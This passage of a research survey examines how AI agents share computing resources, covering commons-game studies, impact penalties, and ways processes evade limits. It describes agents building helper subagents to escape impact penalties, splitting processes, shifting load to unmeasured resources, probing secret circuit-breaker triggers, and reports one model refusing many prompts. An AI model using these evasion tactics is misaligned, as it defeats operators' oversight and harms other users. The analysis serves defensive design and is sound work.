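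Extended reasoning helped there, but in all eleven runs where nobody starved, the agents had voted to remove members. As in the apple game, the resource lasted because there were fewer users. Rehm's measure of overshoot also fell, from 57.7 to 35.0, though smaller groups can stay within a limit more easily. With the treasury, by contrast, all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs by redistributing the stored resources.

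Agents usually voted against removing a member when they could see who it would be. In a controlled test with one law, they approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. On a cluster, a job can often wait in a queue instead of being removed. When a job does have to stop, Rehm's results give the operator a reason to settle the rule before a shortage, when nobody knows whose job it will affect.

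Copies of a recent model that could not communicate used up the resource quickly, even in the original type of game. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games in each of GovSim's three scenarios with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted an average of just over three of the 12 rounds (26.5%). Asking each agent to predict what the others would do raised this only to about four rounds. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

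Under their own prompt, each agent has to work out whether the resource is one where "what one agent takes is taken from the rest", and if so, divide it into shares and take the one that matches its label. This raised the average to about ten rounds, so the model could limit what it took, but it needed instructions for how to share.

Reasoning ability alone doesn't seem to be enough either. Piatti and colleagues found that models that scored well on related reasoning tests also made the resource last longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in a commons game where some agents have power over others, and found a weaker link. GPT-4o and o3 reasoned accurately and survived for a long time, but o4-mini and two other models had almost perfect scores on several reasoning tests and still did worse at survival. Together, these studies don't show a reliable improvement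 in restraint since 2024. Newer models can do well when the resource is plentiful and they can talk, but they still often fail when supply is tight or they must act separately.

### When sophistication makes overload worse

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a resource that refills completely each round, which makes it closer to processor time or bandwidth. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit from a system whose capacity, C, ranged from 1 to 6. The system overloaded if more than C agents requested a unit.

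The agents use six small language models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters each. (One model appears twice.) They don't know the capacity or the number of agents. Each model sees only a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. The surrounding program adds up the probabilities of all the numbers from 0 to C to get F, the forecast chance that there will be room. An agent then requests a unit with probability

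pF + (1 − p)(1 − F),

where p is its disposition. Suppose the forecast chance of room is 0.8. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and makes a request 80% of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and makes one 20% of the time, and an agent with p = 0.5 ignores the forecast.

If there is room, each agent that made a request scores +1 and each that held back scores −1. If the system is overloaded, the scores are reversed. Johnson compared five kinds of group:

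- agents that each flip a coin weighted to make a request with probability C/7
- identical models whose dispositions change with experience
- different models with no learning
- different models whose dispositions change with experience
- different models that also sense one another's dispositions and form "tribes" of similar agents.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two groups mathematically, then ran each of the other three 20 times at every capacity, for 500 rounds per run, and discarded the first 50 rounds of each run.

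When capacity was scarce, the coin flippers overloaded the system least often and the identical learning models overloaded it most often. Groups of different learning models also did badly. Tribes helped somewhat, but at a capacity of 1 the tribal groups still overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds. When capacity was plentiful, the order changed, and the two most sophisticated groups had almost no overload. The crossover came where capacity was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same crossover in groups of 11 and 15.

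### Why the crossover comes at about half

The tribal groups usually split into three agents that followed the forecast, three that opposed it and one on its own. Because the two tribes respond to the same forecast in opposite ways, about three or four agents make a request in a typical round, whatever the capacity. Three requests overload a system with room for two but fit easily in one with room for five. A single tribe may therefore be too large for the system when capacity per agent is below about 0.5, but it fits when the ratio is higher.

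The coin flippers behave differently because their average demand always equals the capacity. By the binomial formula, the chance that seven of them overload the system is between 26% and 36% at every capacity from 1 to 6. Because this chance stays near a third, it will cross any overload rate that falls from over 90% to almost zero as capacity rises.

Tribes also limit swings in demand. When the agents in each bloc act together, the variance of demand can grow with the sum of the squared bloc sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the usual tribes, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven agents act as one bloc. In groups of 15, adding tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity per agent was 0.40, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity per agent was 0.67.

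Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical simple software, and that the same cars with five stations should use diverse models that learn. But the simple software has a large advantage in this comparison, because each copy is preset to request a station with probability C/7, where C is the number of stations. The other agents know neither the number of stations nor the number of cars. The result is better evidence for telling simple agents the right request rate than for making agents less intelligent.

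When the resource is abundant, the agents rarely overload it, but they also leave some of it unused. With a capacity of 6 and three or four requests, two or three units sit idle each round. That is acceptable if the operator only wants to avoid overload, but an operator who wants to finish as much work as possible might prefer the coin flippers.

The scoring rule may explain some of the failures under scarcity. Suppose seven agents share a capacity of 2. If two agents make a request, they score +1 each and the other five score −1 each, for a total of −3. If a third agent joins them, the system overloads, but the total rises to +1 because the four agents that held back now score +1 each. The third agent loses nothing by joining, since it would have scored −1 anyway. The total is highest with one request over capacity when capacity is 1 or 2, and with full use but no overload when capacity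 is 4 or more. The two outcomes tie when capacity is 3. An impact penalty based on the other agents' scores would therefore encourage overload in this game when capacity is very scarce.

Some agents also score well when the system fails, because an agent that stays away during an overload counts as a winner. It avoids a penalty, but nobody gets the resource. At a capacity of 1, agents that followed the forecast in the tribal groups "won" 84.2% of rounds, although the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds.

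Larger models also have trouble with this game. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) told groups of three or four commercial models the capacity and the number of players, and scored them in the same way. They ran the game 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each. With four agents and a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by a fair coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

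The comparison between large and small models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts, which had a large effect. In groups of three with a capacity of 1, "optimist" agents caused an overload in 89% of rounds and "risk-averse" agents in 25%. The results are also inconsistent. Mori and Johnson put 19 of 20 large-model agents from the four-agent groups in a cluster whose members contributed to an overload in about 21% of rounds on average. But if those groups overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent in them must have contributed to an overload in at least 54%. The gap between commercial models and coin flips is the more useful finding, but neither paper tested the strongest models of 2026.

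### The recovered server that nobody tried

Agents can also waste capacity by leaving it unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to complete it on either of two simulated servers. In each round, an agent could choose server A or B, or wait. Server B could complete two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds but could then complete six. Each agent was told to complete its own job before the deadline, and agents couldn't talk to one another.

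Ezaki and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 to test whether agents would try A after it had recovered, even though their capacity report was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable. They sent all the agents to B for two rounds, then let the 12 with unfinished jobs choose. With either the basic instructions or a reminder of rules they already had, the agents did not choose A in any of 1,152 decisions.

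A 69-word description of how A might recover changed this, but only when the report also made clear that its figures were old. When the description came with a compact report, about 1% of agents tried A. When it came with a longer report that timestamped each server's figures separately, 58.3% of Luna agents and 99.3% of Haiku agents did. The description didn't say when A would recover or tell the agents to try it. The agents had failed because they had no reason to think that an old zero might no longer be true, and greed or restraint had little to do with it.

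In the next experiment, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and every agent saw a record of a recent success at A as evidence that it was working. Ezaki and colleagues tested five models, with 24 groups for each. With four of the models (Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5), all or nearly all valid requests went to A, which completed six jobs. Three agents missed their deadlines while B was usually idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many requests to B, the smaller server (147 of 216), so its groups completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

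### Why identical agents choose alike

Nine agents could have completed eight jobs if they had divided themselves sensibly:

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |

A looks like the right choice to each agent because it has more room and is known to work. Copies of one model that read the same prompt have the same probability of choosing A, since nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. If that probability is close to 1, they will probably all choose A. This is a poor choice even for a selfish agent, because when the other eight choose A, it has a two-in-three chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B.

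If every agent has to use the same probability p and choose independently, the expected number of completed jobs is

E[min(M, 6) + min(9 − M, 2)],

where M is the number of agents that choose A. This is highest when p is about 0.74, which gives 7.40 jobs. That is 1.40 more than sending everyone to A, but still short of eight, because chance sometimes sends too many agents to one server. Even at the best p, the group completes all eight jobs only about 54% of the time.

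Yuan and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For five agents and five machines, the limit is 3.8%. A better model can't exceed this limit, which depends only on the number of agents and machines. The agents need something that differs between them, such as a role, a place in a queue or a private random number.

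Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 without explaining what it was for. Groups of nine Sol agents completed 7.25 jobs on average when the agents had different numbers, compared with 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Gemini groups averaged 7.25 and 5.50. The overall proportion of requests to A hardly changed in either model, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices.

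The trick doesn't work for every model. Haiku chose A whatever numbers it had, and Luna almost always did. Opus refused to answer a third of the time when the prompt contained a number. Telling agents how many others were competing didn't solve the problem either. Haiku and Sol did follow a complete rule that assigned agents to servers by number. They followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

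Shared feedback can also synchronise agents over several rounds. In a test with no breakdown, all 16 Luna agents first chose A. The ten that failed saw the request counts and all switched to B, which could take only two of them. The other eight then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. In the earlier two-machine example, old reports made demand swing in a similar way, but here the request counts were only one round old.

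### Overload and underuse

Overload and underuse often occur together. When nine agents choose server A, three are turned away while two places on the other server go unused. In Johnson's abundant conditions, though, the tribal groups avoid overload by leaving units idle. An operator who measured only failed requests, or only idle capacity, would miss part of the loss.

How much an overload costs depends on what the resource does when demand is too high:

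| Experiment | Effect of excess demand | What agents carry forward | Learning during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Bare areas stop producing apples | Learned behaviour | Yes |
| GovSim | The stock shrinks and may collapse | Memories of earlier rounds | No training, but agents can adjust |
| Johnson | Every agent that made a request loses a point | Recent demand and a disposition | Only the disposition, in some groups |
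| Ezaki and colleagues | The server rejects the excess and completes the rest | A record of their own requests | No training |

A busy processor is most like the case in the last row, because it keeps working while some jobs wait. Ezaki and colleagues found that crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when there was a second round in which to finish. A machine that runs out of memory can be more like Johnson's game if the shortage makes several jobs fail at once. The fishery is a good model for a budget or battery that present use can exhaust, but a poor one for processor time.

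All of these environments leave out features that matter on a real machine. No agent can start child processes to claim more places. A request uses one place for one round, or removes some fish or apples, so no agent can hold on to memory it has finished using. None of the simulated jobs puts a real load on a processor, where one job's timing changes how long the others take. The language-model agents keep at most a record of past rounds and don't train on the results, so these experiments can't show how months of learning on a shared cluster would affect their behavior.

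The experiments suggest that even if an impact penalty made each agent take crowding into account, identical agents with identical penalties would still tend to make the same choice. If all nine agents in the server experiment predicted a crowd at A and moved to B to avoid harming the others, they would complete two jobs instead of six.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the experiments in this section applies an impact penalty to several agents that share computing resources. SafeLife tested a penalty on single agents, Pihlakas's sharing environment had two agents but no impact penalty, and RECON divided penalties among robots that didn't compete for a processor or memory.

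The smallest useful test would need one Linux machine and four coding agents running the same model, each with its own software task. Before running its tests, each agent would choose to start one, two or four test workers, which are child processes that run parts of the test suite at the same time. Suppose each worker needs about 500 MB of memory, and the tests finish sooner with more workers. 5 GB of shared memory would fit the agents and eight workers, two per agent. 10 GB would fit the agents and all 16 workers they could start.

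The penalty, D, could be the fraction of the memory other agents request that they can't get. If there is room for eight workers and an agent takes four places when the others want six, the others are two short, so D is 1/3. As in Overman and Bayati's method, a small program could subtract λD from the agent's own rating of each option and carry out the option with the highest result, so the model wouldn't need to be trained. The researchers would choose λ in separate trial runs.

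The test should compare four rules, each with scarce and plentiful memory:

- no penalty
- a penalty, with all four agents choosing at once
- the same penalty, with agents choosing one at a time in random order and seeing up-to-date requests
- no penalty, but an operating-system limit of two workers each when memory is short.

In one version, agents take turns because identical agents may all increase their use at once and then all cut back, like the nine processes in the bandwidth example that all read the same outdated report that the line was empty.

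With 20 groups for each combination, the test would need 160 runs, or about 27 hours on one machine at ten minutes a run. The researchers should treat each group as one observation because its four agents affect one another. They should record completed tasks, killed processes, the longest wait, memory left idle while an agent is waiting, and how long each agent keeps memory after its tests finish.

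The penalty would pass the test if groups completed more tasks with it than without it when memory was scarce, and no fewer when memory was plentiful. If the operating-system limit worked just as well, the operator of a single machine would have little reason to use a penalty. The main reason to use one would then be to manage resources that no single operator controls.

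## Does restraint survive processes that split, shift their use or refuse limits?

The experiment proposed above gives each agent one task and one kind of memory to compete for, and the experimenter decides which agents have an impact penalty. Outside an experiment, a process can start other processes to act for it, move its load to a resource that nobody measures, or run without a penalty.

### One process becomes five

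Suppose ten processes share a processor equally, so each has 10%. If one of them divides into five, the scheduler counts 14 processes. The five together get 5/14 of the processor, about 36%, and each of the other nine drops from 10% to about 7%. In general, a process that shares with n − 1 others and divides into k gets

k/(n − 1 + k).

This keeps rising with k, so only the overhead of running more processes gives it a reason to stop.

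Splitting also benefits an owner when no scheduler allocates shares. In the bandwidth game, nine selfish processes each earn 0.010. If one owner replaces its process with five equally selfish ones, 13 processes share the line and each earns 0.005. The owner's total rises from 0.010 to 0.026, while everyone else's earnings fall by about half.

An impact penalty with λ = 1 keeps the total at its maximum here, but an owner can still get a larger share by running more processes. If the 13 processes make equal demands, they fill half the line and earn 0.25 in all, the best possible result. The owner with five processes gets 0.096 of the 0.25, compared with 0.028 if it had run only one, and the other eight processes get 0.019 each.

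Some penalties even reward splitting. In the memory example where 9 units earned 2.3, no flat charge per unit could make the process stop at 4, but a penalty on the square of the fraction taken could. If a process takes a fraction u of the machine through k children, each taking u/k, the squared penalties add up to

k × (u/k)² = u²/k.

The penalty therefore falls by a factor of k. At λ = 3, a single process scores 0.52 with 4 units and −0.13 with 9, so it takes 4. If it spreads the 9 units over just two child processes, the score for 9 rises to 1.09, so it takes all 9.

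A process can't reduce a flat per-unit charge by splitting, because the total charge for 9 units is the same however many processes hold them. If the per-unit charge needs to rise with use, the designer has to know which processes belong together so that the charge can be based on their combined use.

### Counting by owner

The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to the combined use of all an owner's processes. Each of the ten owners then keeps 10% of the processor, and the five children get 2% each. The squared penalty on the owner's total is u² again. This is fairly easy on a single Linux machine because a new process starts in the same control group as its parent, so an agent's children count against the agent's limit unless something with the right permissions moves them.

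Someone still has to decide what counts as an owner. If each research group is one owner, a group of fifty people gets the same share as one person working alone. If each person is an owner, the head of a group can get fifty shares by asking fifty students to submit jobs. The operator can correct for either problem with weights, but must first decide how large each group's share should be.

Shared services make usage records less accurate. When an agent sends a heavy search to a database, the records assign the processor time to the database, and the agent appears idle. The operator can charge the right owner only if the database records which client sent each request.

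One owner can also pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, discusses these attacks and cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person, although the researchers may have missed some people.

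Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to a person others can verify. They concede that identity checks are hard to scale. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people host themselves, and nobody can impose a shared standard on them in an open environment.

They also suggest looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. This could produce false alarms, because agents running the same model for different people also behave alike, as the nine agents that all chose the same server did.

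Counting resource use by owner should work well on a university cluster, where each account belongs to a known person. It works less well if an agent compromises other people's agents and acts through them, because its use is then counted against the victims.

### A helper that the penalty does not count

Adding up resource use does not fix a related weakness in attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalises changes in an agent's own abilities, so an agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building a *subagent*, a second agent whose abilities are not included in the penalty.

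In one of several cases in Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which is eight moves away at the start, so its ability to achieve that goal is γ⁸. Moving closer raises that ability, which brings a penalty. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so the robot has to take a winding route of 28 moves.

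The robot can instead assemble a helper from nearby parts. The helper takes the short corridor and reaches the blue button in nine moves. The first robot stays where it was, eight moves from the red button, so its own ability hasn't changed and it gets no penalty. Building the helper is the better plan if construction takes fewer than 19 moves.

The trick works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed when the robot shouted "go south!", the robot could reach the red button through it, and the robot's ability would rise. Likewise, a child process on a cluster would add to what its parent can do if it took instructions from the parent, but not if it ignored them. The penalty would therefore favour children that ignore their parents, which are harder to stop.

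That example uses an inaction baseline. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, has a larger gap:

1. The robot programs the helper to wait for two turns and then do whatever the robot wanted.
2. While it builds the helper, its quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so no step changes its ability.
3. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, so it gets no penalty whatever the helper does.

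Looking further ahead closes part of this gap. If the comparison assumes the robot will do nothing for several turns, it matches what the robot really does, so the helper can't behave well in the imagined future and differently in the real one.

*Appendix*, an earlier post by Armstrong, shows how much power a helper could gain. In its example, any robot that enters an alcove along a corridor permanently gains the ability to teleport. The penalised robot zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest alcove. If it can build a helper, the helper walks straight into an alcove and gains the power the penalty was supposed to prevent.

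Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade under an inaction baseline. In another of Armstrong's examples, the robot has to give its own legs to the helper, so it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. Similarly, a process loses ability if it hands its whole memory quota to an independent child, but not if it gets a new quota for the child.

Naiff and Goel conclude that subagents don't directly defeat relative reachability, which counts only losses. But a powerful enough agent could do a lot of damage and still keep every state within reach. They also point out that an agent may not need to build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it.

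For memory, a penalty on the units that others have lost is a better defence, but it also depends on the baseline. Under a stepwise baseline, a parent could avoid the penalty by starting a child and then doing nothing while the child filled the memory. To prevent this, the comparison made when the child starts has to cover a long enough period to include what the child will take.

### Turner's replies

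Armstrong's examples are evidence against Turner's earlier expectation that AUP would handle helpers. *Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one, because the measure doesn't depend on who is to blame. A commenter on *Appendix* who appears to be Turner agreed that an agent's measured power can stop tracking its actual power, and called this the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

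Turner then argued that using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal in AUP should remove the incentive to build a helper. For the agent to avoid the penalty, the helper would have to stop it from becoming better able to achieve that goal. But the agent wanted a helper in order to achieve the goal, so it would have little reason to build one.

Armstrong replied that the agent can program the helper to act differently depending on when it is finished. If the helper is finished on schedule, it holds the agent back for one turn before pursuing the goal. If it is finished a turn late, it pursues the goal immediately. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to equally good results at each step, so the penalty for building is zero.

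Turner acknowledged that this problem remained after all the other improvements, but expected a better comparison with inaction to solve it, as design changes had solved earlier problems. Turner also broadly agreed with Armstrong's more general point that an agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it. On a cluster, an agent might give up permission to use memory for anything except its task and then take all the memory.

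These are theoretical arguments about agents that plan perfectly in worlds designed to expose the flaw. They don't show how often a trained agent would find such a plan. A cluster also has an advantage over a gridworld, because the operating system records which process started which. But a helper doesn't have to be a child process. An agent could schedule the system to start a large job after the agent has exited. Armstrong makes a similar point with the example of a robot that sets a boulder rolling to do its work, although nobody would call the boulder an agent.

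### Moving the load somewhere else

A penalty on one resource gives a process a reason to use another. Suppose a job has to keep 8 units of data either in memory or on a shared disk. Reading from disk is slower, so the job loses 0.05 for each unit it keeps there. Other users lose 0.1 for each unit in memory and 0.3 for each unit on disk, because constant disk reads slow the file system for everyone.

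| Charge per unit | Where the job keeps its data | Loss to other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | Memory | 0.8 |
| 0.1 for memory | Disk | 2.4 |
| 0.1 for memory, 0.3 for disk | Memory | 0.8 |

The job's memory use causes 0.1 of harm, and the penalty for it is also 0.1. Switching to disk loses the job only 0.05, so it switches, and the harm triples. An operator who measured only memory would see the measured harm fall to zero.

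A process will generally switch to the best alternative resource when the charge is larger than what it would lose by switching, so the operator should measure the closest substitutes first. Coding agents have many substitutes, such as recalculating a result instead of storing it, or sending work to a hosted model instead of using the local processor. Dominant resource fairness covers several resources at once, but only the ones on the operator's list.

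Some shifts in use are harmless. If a job moves from the afternoon to an idle machine at midnight, the charge has had the effect the operator intended.

A process may also move its activity out of the operator's reach, which Reid and colleagues call "substrate escape". They describe it mainly as something an outsider induces, for example by asking an agent to continue an exchange on another service, and they recommend restricting agents to a list of approved services. Such a list would also stop an agent from avoiding a local limit by moving its load to an outside service, but the agent could still move its load between approved services.

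### Crowding just below a limit

A threshold can change how much processes request without changing what they need. Suppose any job that requests more than 4 units of memory has to wait for approval, and the wait costs it 0.4. A job that would ideally use a units, but runs with m, loses 0.1 × (a − m)². It will settle for 4 units and skip the wait if

0.1 × (a − 4)² < 0.4,

which means a is less than 6. All the jobs that wanted between 4 and 6 units now request exactly 4. Jobs that wanted more than 6 wait for approval and request the full amount.

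The limit moderates the jobs in the middle, but it also hides how much they need. The operator's records show many requests for 4 units and none between 4 and 6, so the operator may conclude that most jobs need 4 units. Splitting weakens the limit further. A job that wants 9 units can, if its work can be divided, run as three jobs of 3 units each and never wait.

A charge that starts at zero and rises gradually keeps jobs from clustering at the threshold. If the charge for using m units, when m is above 4, is 0.1 × (m − 4)², a job that wants 6 units requests 5, and one that wants 5 requests 4.5. But this charge rises faster than use, so splitting a job would lower its total charge, and the operator again needs to add up use by owner.

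*Circuit breakers* are automatic controls that slow or pause activity when use of a resource gets too high. As another defence, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping their trigger conditions secret so that agents can't game them. A fixed trigger for each process wouldn't stay secret for long. If it lies between 0 and 10 units and each request reveals whether it is higher or lower, an agent can halve the range each time and find the trigger to within about 0.3 units after five requests. The triggers Reid and colleagues describe depend on total use and are harder to find, because other agents' demand keeps changing. But secrecy also makes it harder for a cooperative agent to stay within the limit.

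### When some processes refuse

In the bandwidth game, a process gains at the others' expense if it breaks an agreement to hold back. The table shows what happens as more of the nine processes refuse to hold back, assuming the selfish ones adjust to one another and the moderate ones each keep to 1/18 of the line.

| Selfish processes | Earnings of each selfish process | Earnings of each moderate process | Combined earnings |
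|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.028 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.113 |
| 9 | 0.010 | – | 0.090 |

When three of the nine processes are selfish, each of the three earns only what it would have earned if all nine had been moderate. If a fourth turns selfish, all four earn less than that. But a moderate process always earns more by turning selfish, whatever the others do. Even the last moderate process would raise its earnings from 0.006 to 0.010.

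Processes with an impact penalty can do worse than processes with a fixed limit. A process with λ = 1 adds demand only until the total reaches half the line, so it takes less when another process takes more. With eight penalised processes and one selfish one, in the only equilibrium the selfish process takes half the line and the other eight take nothing. Lowering λ to 0.9 barely helps, because the eight then earn 0.003 each while the selfish process earns 0.225. At λ = 1, combined earnings are still at their maximum of 0.25, so an operator who looked only at the total would miss the problem.

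One remedy is to penalize a process for reducing another's use only up to that other process's fair share, here 1/18. The eight processes then have less reason to give way to the selfish one. At λ = 1, each would earn 0.013, and the selfish process would earn 0.124. The selfish process still gains a lot by refusing, but the others can do some work.

### What happens when people copy successful processes

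People tend to keep and copy software that finishes its work, which can remove moderate processes from a population even if no process changes its behaviour. Suppose the line always has nine processes, and each kind's share of them is proportional to its total earnings in the previous round. If one of the nine is selfish at the start, the selfish share rises to 38% after one round, 79% after three and 96% after six, treating fractions of a process as averages. Combined earnings fall towards 0.09, even though people favour the processes that earn the most in every round.

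Miller and Drexler considered this kind of selection in *Comparative Ecology*, a companion to *Markets and Computation*. They start with Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played a game in pairs. Each program scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both tournaments.

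Axelrod also simulated populations in which a program's score determined how many copies it had in the next generation. Miller and Drexler call programs that defect first "con men" and programs that never retaliate "suckers". Con men spread quickly when there are many suckers, but then they run out of suckers to exploit, and Tit for Tat drives them to extinction.

Which strategy spreads depends on the mix in the population. In games of 200 moves where con men always defect, a con man scores 1,000 points against a sucker but only 204 against Tit for Tat, while Tit for Tat and suckers score 600 against each other. A few con men can therefore invade a mixture of suckers and Tit for Tat only if suckers make up more than about half of it. In a population of con men, Tit for Tat starts to spread once it makes up about 0.25% of the population.

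The moderate processes in the bandwidth game are suckers in this sense, because they hold back whatever the others do. They can't easily copy Tit for Tat, which retaliates only against the opponent that defected. A process that punishes a selfish neighbour by demanding more bandwidth also harms the seven others that held back, so a shared resource needs a way to penalise only the offender.

Miller and Drexler argue that the rules of an ecosystem determine which strategies succeed. Animals can take food and energy from one another by force, so selection can favour predators. In an idealised computer market, programs can get others' resources only by trade, so selection favours programs that do things their owners or customers will pay for. They thought software could enforce property rights so strictly that programs "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light".

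The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that real systems can enforce rules so perfectly. A login node without limits is also closer to the biological case, because a process gets whatever it takes first. Miller and Drexler call many of their conclusions hypotheses to be tested, and their direct evidence comes from Axelrod's tournaments, not from programs competing for processors.

### Monitoring, quotas and sanctions

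The usual reply to this pessimism is that people do manage to share common resources. Reid and colleagues cite classical findings that a commons can last under institutional conditions such as monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions (penalties that increase with repeated offences).

In the bandwidth game, a process gains about 0.049 per round by breaking an agreement that the other eight keep. If monitoring detects a quarter of violations, the sanction must reduce its payoff by at least 0.20 to remove the gain. That is the payoff from keeping the agreement for a little over seven rounds, so an eight-round suspension would be enough.

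The main reason to start with a milder sanction is that the monitor can make mistakes. If it wrongly flags an honest process in 5% of rounds, a sanction of 0.20 reduces that process's earnings by an average of 0.010 per round, or more than a third. Under graduated sanctions, the first offence might bring only a warning, the next a temporary slowdown, and later ones a suspension. An honest process would then rarely face more than a warning, as long as old offences expire. But a process that can return under a new name can pass as a first offender every time, so graduated sanctions require counting offences by owner.

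Reid and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents that belong to different organisations but operate under an agreed set of rules. In one of their examples, the agents share a pool of credits for a software service, and the pool refills every day. Each agent uses the service freely because it helps with its own task. The credits run out early, and all the agents' work stops, even if they used very little.

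They don't think voluntary restraint can solve this, because an organisation that tells its agents to hold back will soon lose out to those that don't. They recommend that the agreement require usage limits or explicit sustainability goals, and that participants test their agents together in simulation. The shared system should also control access to the resource through prices, quotas or rationing, with circuit breakers to slow or pause activity if total use gets too high.

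These measures cover monitoring and quotas better than graduated sanctions. The circuit breakers become stricter in stages, but they respond to total use, so a system-wide pause stops moderate agents along with the one that caused the problem. To change a selfish agent's incentives, the operator would also need to slow or suspend that agent individually.

Reid and colleagues cite GovSim and research on social dilemmas as evidence that agents overuse shared resources. The research on social dilemmas suggests that agents may take more when they see others doing so. Their discussion of shared resources describes no trial in which quotas or sanctions kept AI agents within a limit, so they argue for these remedies by analogy with other kinds of commons. The nearest test is Rehm's simulated fishery, where binding laws alone brought no clear improvement. However, the agents chose those laws themselves,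 so the result is weak evidence about limits that an operator imposes.

On a single cluster, the operator can already do most of what the argument requires: measure use, enforce quotas and suspend an account that belongs to a known person. This is harder between organisations, because each organisation sees only its own agents' records unless their agreement requires sharing. Reid and colleagues find no authority that could set rules for all agents on the open internet. They mostly advise organisations to limit what their own agents can do and to treat unknown agents as untrusted.
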